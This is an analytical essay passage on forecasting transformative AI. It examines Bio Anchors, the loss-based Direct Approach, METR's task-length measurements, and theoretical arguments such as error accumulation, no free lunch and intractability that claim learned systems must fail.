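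Data and algorithms are also harder to separate than the formula implies. K and α describe how efficiently models learned with 2020 methods. When researchers find a way to reach the same performance with less data, K falls, which counts as algorithmic progress in the forecasting model. Underestimating that progress therefore partly meant assuming that sample complexity would change slowly from its 2020 level, and no theorem in the report addressed how fast it would change.

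*Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the model was not mostly sound, because estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. The claim that this was the hard part is persuasive. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had already pointed out that the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and questioned whether it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The claim that Cotra got the estimate seriously wrong goes further than the evidence, because the true requirement is still unknown.

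### How loss limits what a judge can detect

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It uses a model's loss to estimate how much text an expert would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. The method needs no estimate of the brain's computing power.

A language model's loss per token is the entropy of human text, which no predictor can remove, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's predictions. This divergence is the excess loss, Δ, measured in nats per token. It is zero only if the model's probabilities exactly match those of human writing.

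Imagine a judge who knows both sets of probabilities and starts out undecided between "human" and "model". Each token shifts the logarithm of the odds by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. If a person wrote the text, the average shift is Δ in favor of "human". Suppose the judge stops on becoming 90% sure of either answer, when the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.2. One time in ten the verdict is wrong, so the average distance moved toward the right answer is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. The judge therefore reads, on average,

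1.76/Δ tokens.

With an excess loss of 0.1 nats, that is about 18 tokens. With 0.01 nats, it is 176.

If the model wrote the text, the evidence builds up at a different rate, which the training loss doesn't measure. Pinsker's inequality implies that in both cases, a judge who reads n tokens and then guesses is right with a probability of at most 1/2 + √(nΔ/8), so being right 90% of the time takes at least 1.28/Δ tokens. A low loss therefore guarantees that no judge, however capable, can reliably tell whether the model wrote a short sample.

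People are worse judges than this ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that an expert learns more slowly from each token, and so needs more tokens by a constant factor, the slowdown. They suggest measuring it by asking people to distinguish real text from a model's output. They then use Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to calculate how much compute a model needs to reach the necessary loss. *Now this is forecasting* contrasts this use of observed scaling laws with Cotra's indirect comparison between AI and brains.

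### Why the answer is an upper bound

The argument assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be about as competent as that person. But a model can be competent without passing that test. A program can play Go extremely well in a style that no one would mistake for a human's, and a model could write reliable software long before it could reproduce every habit of human programmers. Copying people closely enough to fool an expert may therefore take more compute than doing their jobs, so the calculation gives an upper bound on the compute those jobs require. Barnett and Besiroglu call this bound "soft" because it holds only if the scaling law continues for many more orders of magnitude.

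The bound also holds only for the kind of text used in the calculation. A model that perfectly imitated the average web page would be indistinguishable from the average web author, but that would not be enough for it to run a laboratory. Forecasters who want a bound for scientific research need a scaling law for scientists' work, including the parts they never write down.

The bound is very sensitive to quantities that nobody has measured. Epoch AI's refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' data gave a parameter exponent of about 0.35. If the optimal parameter count grows as the square root of compute, the excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.175. It then takes about 500,000 times as much compute to produce text ten times longer before an expert can identify it.

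Barnett and Besiroglu guessed that the slowdown was between about 10 and 289, and that transformative work required between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens of convincing text (both ranges run from the 15th to the 85th percentile). At the exponent of −0.175, going from one end of the first range to the other changes the required compute by a factor of more than 10⁸, and the second range changes it by more than 10⁹. Barnett and Besiroglu described their estimates as highly speculative. They also had to adjust their distribution because it put some probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI.

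The central values, a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens, imply an excess loss Δ of 0.0045 nats. Nobody can observe the entropy of human text directly, so Δ is measured from a fitted estimate of it. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit gave 1.69 nats per token, and Epoch AI's refit gave 1.82. These estimates differ by almost 30 times the excess loss that the forecast depends on.

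The Direct Approach has one clear advantage over biological anchors: researchers could test its predictions today. It predicts how long a passage a model of a given size can write before experts recognize it as machine-written. The Direct Approach objects that models like Cotra's forecast only human-level AI, which leaves nothing to check along the way.

### Why loss is a poor guide to particular abilities

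Both forecasts need a link between a training quantity and useful work. The Direct Approach makes this link by requiring near-perfect imitation. Most forecasters want to know what a model can do long before it reaches that point, and its average loss is much less useful for predicting that.

One reason is that averaging dilutes improvements on rare tokens. Suppose only one token in 10,000 requires a certain kind of mathematical reasoning. If the model's loss on those tokens falls by one nat, which nearly triples the probability of the correct token, the average loss falls by only 0.0001 nats. That change would be too small to see on a scaling curve, although the model might have gone from failing at the task to succeeding.

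Another reason is that test scores depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 35%. It answers correctly if the most probable wrong option has 30%, but incorrectly if that option has 45%. The loss on the correct option is the same in both cases. In 2024 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues identified this as a main reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. As models grow, loss on the correct answer falls smoothly, but predicting the score also requires knowing how the probability of each wrong answer changes.

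In a 2025 analysis of published scaling results, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues found that performance on tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently minor changes to the experiment could alter the pattern completely. Loss has been much more predictable, following smooth power laws over many orders of magnitude. Forecasters may still do better by averaging over many tasks, since sudden gains on different tasks come at different times.

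Developers also change models after pretraining, the stage that scaling laws describe. According to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody could have predicted that jump from pretraining loss, because much of it came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when answering. The same is true of many of the largest gains since then.

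### The record of trends and expert forecasts

The main alternative is to extrapolate past performance. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for those it cannot yet do. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come toward human-level ability over the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. A 2016 table by Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, listed what AI could and couldn't do at the time, but left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, all important uses of AI by 2025.

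For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil prefers to reason from the resources that brains use. The best-regarded example is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, which combined an estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain with the falling price of computing to predict human-level AI in 2029. Erdil's own calculation treats the development of AI algorithms as a search. Evolution's search used at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any order of magnitude between those figures, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives about a 20% chance of success, which Erdil halved to allow for errors in the model.

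This estimate is easy to follow, but its result depends mostly on its premises. It assumes that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and a different assumption would give a different probability. It also contains no theorem about learning. The failures of extrapolation that Erdil lists are real, but they are selected examples. Cotra also reasoned from the brain, and her forecast now looks about 20 years too late to many forecasters.

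Systematic records are more useful. In the survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, the median respondent was almost exactly right about FrontierMath and about RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Epoch AI reports that the median was too low by about 13 percentage points on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and by 20 on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. All of these benchmarks already had measurable scores when people made their forecasts, so the results fit Erdil's claim about where extrapolation works.

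The underestimates grew over a slightly longer period. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, according to the October 2026 review of past forecasts. Models passed that level in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion in July.

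Todd's review covers one period of unusually fast progress, so it can't show that forecasters are always too cautious, but it does suggest that they should check a model's growth rates before refining its theory of learning. The part of Cotra's model that failed worst was itself a trend, extrapolated from image classifiers to a very different task. Marius Hobbhahn, whose criticism Alexander singles out as accurate, had argued that the model's growth rates should have been probability distributions instead of single numbers. A wide enough distribution for algorithmic progress would have raised the small probability the forecast gave to early dates, whatever value Cotra had chosen for α.

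## Arguments that learned systems must fail: error accumulation, no free lunch and intractability

In Cotra's model, tasks with long horizons take a lot of computing power to learn. Some theorists have gone further and argued that learned systems will fail at long tasks, or at human-level intelligence in general, however much computing power developers use. The best-known argument of this kind concerns language models, which write one token at a time and base each new token on what they have already written.

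### Errors that accumulate

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, declared that such models "are doomed". Let e be the probability that any new token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.01 and n is 1,000, this is about one in 23,000. Halving e only doubles the length a model can manage at a given success rate. LeCun's slides describe the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. In spring 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

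Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it, namely that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But the argument does not need independence. If eᵢ is the chance that token i is wrong when all the earlier ones are right, the chance of a perfect answer is the product of the terms (1 − eᵢ), whether or not errors are independent.

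The assumption that the error rate is constant matters more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on each of its first 100 tokens, while it settles on an approach, and makes no errors after that. Its chance of getting everything right is about 37% for any answer of 100 tokens or more.

The argument assumes that errors are permanent. If the model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of permanent errors falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises from 0.00004 to about 0.9. Miranda suggests treating the model as being in one of two states, on track or off track. If it goes wrong with probability e at each step while on track, and recovers with probability r at each step while off track, then in the long run it is on track a fraction r/(r + e) of the time. With e at 0.01 and r at 0.1, that is 91%, however long the text. Recovery helps when only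 the end result matters, as in a program that has to work, but not when an early mistake does lasting damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

An outside check can have the same effect without making the model more accurate. At an error rate of 1% per token, a model that had to restart a 1,000-token answer after each failed attempt would need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. Suppose instead that a program checks each block of 100 tokens and makes the model rewrite any block that contains an error. Each block has a 37% chance of being correct, so it takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole answer takes about 2,700 tokens.

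Commenters on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post from the GPT-4 era, raised the same issue. One objected that a model reasoning step by step can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. Another defended a different version of LeCun's argument, in which any divergence between a model's predictions and human writing adds up over a long text, making the text exponentially less probable as a sample of human writing. This version is correct, and Barnett and Besiroglu's ideal judge relies on the same accumulation to identify a machine's writing. But text that no human would have written can still be true and useful. The poster replied that it matters whether each step makes sense, not whether a person might have produced the whole sequence.

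The defender also conceded that the problem comes from pure imitation, not from writing one token at a time. A model trained on many examples of its own mistakes and their corrections could stay coherent for a long time, but he doubted that anyone would ever collect enough examples. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers now gives models roughly this kind of practice, because they train on their own attempts.

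### The theorem for imitation learning

Theorists had worked out a more careful version of the argument for programs that learn by watching an expert, such as a driver. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a program that errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters. A single error can put the program in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no demonstrations to follow and may get every remaining step wrong. Over H steps, the expected number of wrong steps can therefore reach about εH²/2. If ε is 0.0001 and H is 1,000, that is about 50 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if each error spoiled only one step.

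The usual remedy was to have the expert also label the situations that the program's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues proposed one such method, DAgger, in 2011. Its total loss grows in proportion to H instead of H², provided that an expert who took over after a single mistake could recover with little further loss.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do much better than the 2010 analysis suggests. They analyzed programs that learn by minimizing logarithmic loss, as language models do, and counted whole demonstrations instead of single steps. Until a program first departs from the expert, both face the same situations, so the chance that it departs at some point is the same whether it acts alone or predicts the expert's actions along the expert's route. Complete demonstrations provide direct evidence about that chance.

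Suppose a task ends in success or failure and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program's success rate is then below the expert's by at most

8 ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of rules that the program could learn. The length of the task does not appear. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify a rule, 100,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most about 5.6 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. In LeCun's terms, e is not a fixed property of the learner. Longer demonstrations contain more evidence per example, and e shrinks to match.

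The result assumes that the class of rules includes the expert's own and that one rule, or one set of weights, governs every step, as in a transformer. If each step required a separate rule, ln|Π| would grow with H and the dependence on length would return. Human writers are also less predictable than the expert in the theorem. Foster and colleagues proved that when the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall generally shrinks like 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow like H² if each step has its own reward.

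Experiments by Foster and colleagues agreed with the theory for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where programs that imitated longer demonstrations did as well as those that imitated shorter ones, or slightly better. In simplified tests on text generation, performance was largely independent of length, although they call those results "more nuanced".

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies how the number of training examples needed depends on the length of a model's reasoning. An unknown rule generates a sequence of T tokens, the last of which is the answer. If the training examples show only the answers, the number needed can grow with T at practically any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class of rules. If they also show all the intermediate tokens, the number does not depend on T.

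One of their constructions shows why. The rule outputs successive bits of a hidden string, starting from the point the prompt has reached. An example with only the final answer reveals one bit of the string, while an example with the full reasoning reveals T consecutive bits.

Hanneke and colleagues assume a finite vocabulary, a single correct answer and a class of rules with finite VC dimension. Their theorem also covers only the number of examples needed, not the computation, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find the rule. Still, it removes any general reason to think that longer reasoning must take more examples to learn, at least where people have written the reasoning down.

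### METR's measurements of task length

To measure how success changes with the length of a task, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on the tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, an ability that LeCun's formula leaves out.

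The growth then sped up. METR's (2026) revised estimates in January gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. That month Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

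Any one of these measurements is compatible with a constant rate of permanent errors. If a model fails at a steady rate per hour of human work, its horizon is ln 2 divided by that rate, so growth from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours means that the rate fell by a factor of roughly 27. The comparison is approximate because the tasks changed. These results do not refute the formula, but it was never a reason to expect e to stay large, and the forecast LeCun drew from it has done badly. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things these models were not good for. METR's longer tasks require planning and tools, and the models that now solve most of FrontierMath still write one token at a time.

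The philosopher Toby Ord examined the constant-rate idea in 2025. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate has a half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then succeeds on a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data reasonably well. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% and 50% horizons were about 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio closer to a quarter.

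Repeated attempts at the same task provide a harder test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent failed at the constant rate implied by its horizon, all six runs would end the same way on only 3% to 7% of these tasks.

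Most of the failures therefore came from differences between tasks. The agent could do some two-hour tasks reliably and could not do others at all. Averaging over such tasks can produce a smooth curve of success against length even if errors hardly accumulate within any of them. Developers also gain less from running an agent again, because another attempt rarely helps with a task that the agent consistently fails.

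### High reliability and work that nobody can check

Error accumulation remains a serious concern for tasks where a 50% success rate is useless. The next table applies Ord's formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last column shows how long the model's successors would take to reach a 27-hour horizon at the higher success rate, if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months at every success rate.

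| Required success rate | Longest task | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | none |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 34 months |

An employer who needs 99.9% reliability could trust this model only with tasks of about two minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's larger gap between its 50% and 80% horizons suggests that the true figures could be worse. But if the trend holds, requiring even 99.9% reliability only adds a delay of about three years. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. It does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

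The pessimists have a stronger case on work without clear feedback, because a model can repair its errors only if something reveals them. METR's tasks have success criteria that a computer can check, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from the November update that depended on judgment. When models designed new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

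*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to a problem, while employees already know their own projects and finish sooner. Forecasts of research automation should still start from the internal figures, since they concern the work in question. Neither comparison shows how much of the gap comes from accumulated errors and how much from missing knowledge or poor judgment at the outset.

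### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem applies even more broadly, to every learner and to tasks of every length. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible target function is equally likely, all learners have the same average error on inputs they have not seen.

A small example illustrates most of the no-free-lunch proof. Three bits can form eight different inputs, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to label them 0 or 1. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of five inputs, which leaves eight possible labelings. For each of the three remaining inputs, four of these labelings give 1 and four give 0. If all eight are equally likely, any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. A sophisticated learner therefore does no better on the remaining inputs than one that guesses at random or one that predicts the opposite of whatever pattern it finds.

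François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, used the no free lunch theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people. He argued that because no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialized for some set of problems, as human intelligence is for human life. He concluded that a machine could not become arbitrarily intelligent just by improving its own program.

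Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, replied that the no free lunch theorem describes a world of complete disorder. Averaged over all possible problems, humans do no better than chimpanzees, but in the actual world they have done many things chimpanzees cannot, including traveling to the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for. The real world is orderly enough for the same abilities to work on a huge range of problems. The theorem does not rule out a machine that exceeds people by as much as people exceed chimpanzees.

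Chollet's inference therefore depends on weighting every possible problem equally. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues, including Wilson, argued that real problems come from a very different distribution. A classifier that predicts labels well can also be used to compress them, because one can store the classifier and a list of its mistakes instead of the labels. But very few labelings are compressible. A code can shorten at most about one in 2^1,660 of the possible labelings of CIFAR-10's training images by 1% or more. If all labelings were equally likely, networks would almost never generalize, just as they failed to in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment.

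Real datasets are among the tiny minority of possible datasets that can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues also found that datasets from different fields share structure. Convolutional networks, though designed for images, could compress the labels of tabular datasets unrelated to images. Even untrained language models, with random weights, assigned higher probability to simpler sequences. An inductive bias toward simplicity can therefore help with many unrelated problems, though it still has to match the problem.

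The theorem establishes that no learner succeeds without some such match. A forecaster can reasonably ask whether a new field shares the regularities that made earlier ones learnable, and should be cautious where an opponent deliberately removes them, as in encryption. The theorem gives no estimate of how many fields are like that. It also cannot support a forecast that machines will stay below human level, because it covers human learners too and ranks them no higher than any other learner. Chollet had other reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, such as inventors' dependence on their surroundings and the bottlenecks that slow any large system as it grows. Those are claims about science and society that do not depend on the theorem.

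### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued that learning human-like behavior from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required grows too fast for any realistic computer. They made the problem as easy as they could. An engineer can draw as many examples as needed of situations and suitable behaviors. The engineer has to find a program, within a length limit, that chooses a suitable behavior noticeably more often than chance, and such a program is guaranteed to exist.

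The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose an efficient method can always find such a program.
2. Take any source of examples for which one of two things is true: some short program predicts the source perfectly, or no short program beats chance. Deciding which is true is a hard problem, according to a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara.
3. Run the supposed method on the source and test the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, a perfect one must exist. If it doesn't, none does.
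4. This would solve the hard problem efficiently, which is impossible unless a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard, known as NP, is easy for computers that can toss coins.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that no such method exists and that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" that differ greatly from human minds. They were arguing mainly against the belief that human-level AI is inevitable.

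Later that year, Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The method in step 1 has to work only on human behavior, but the hard sources in step 2 can be of any kind, so the method could fail on those sources and still work on human behavior. To complete the proof, one would have to show that human behavior can be as hard to learn as the hardest of those sources.

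The rest of the proof uses no facts about people. If it showed that human behavior is intractable to learn, it would also show that digit recognition is intractable, because handwritten digits and their labels could replace the human examples. Yet networks have recognized digits with an error rate below 1% for decades. The proof supports a narrower result, that no efficient method can learn every source that a short program could predict. For example, no efficient method can learn a secure cipher.

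Guerzhoy identified two further obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for the particular inductive biases that any actual learning system has.

Defenders of the theorem could correctly answer that nobody has proved human behavior to be one of the easy cases, but that leaves the question open. Current language models already choose suitable responses far more often than chance, which is all the theorem requires for success. They don't strictly refute the theorem, because it concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, and any one system handles situations of limited size. For the same reason, the theorem sets no limit on what a system of a given size can do, and a forecaster can't derive a date or a level of performance from it.

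Some human behavior is probably hard to learn from examples. Nobody could infer a person's password from everything else that person has typed, and a scientist's choice of experiment may depend on knowledge the scientist never writes down. These cases resemble the tasks without feedback on which METR found models weakest, because the available data contain little evidence about the right output. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that human-level AI is not a mathematical certainty, since no theorem guarantees that training will find a program as capable as a person.
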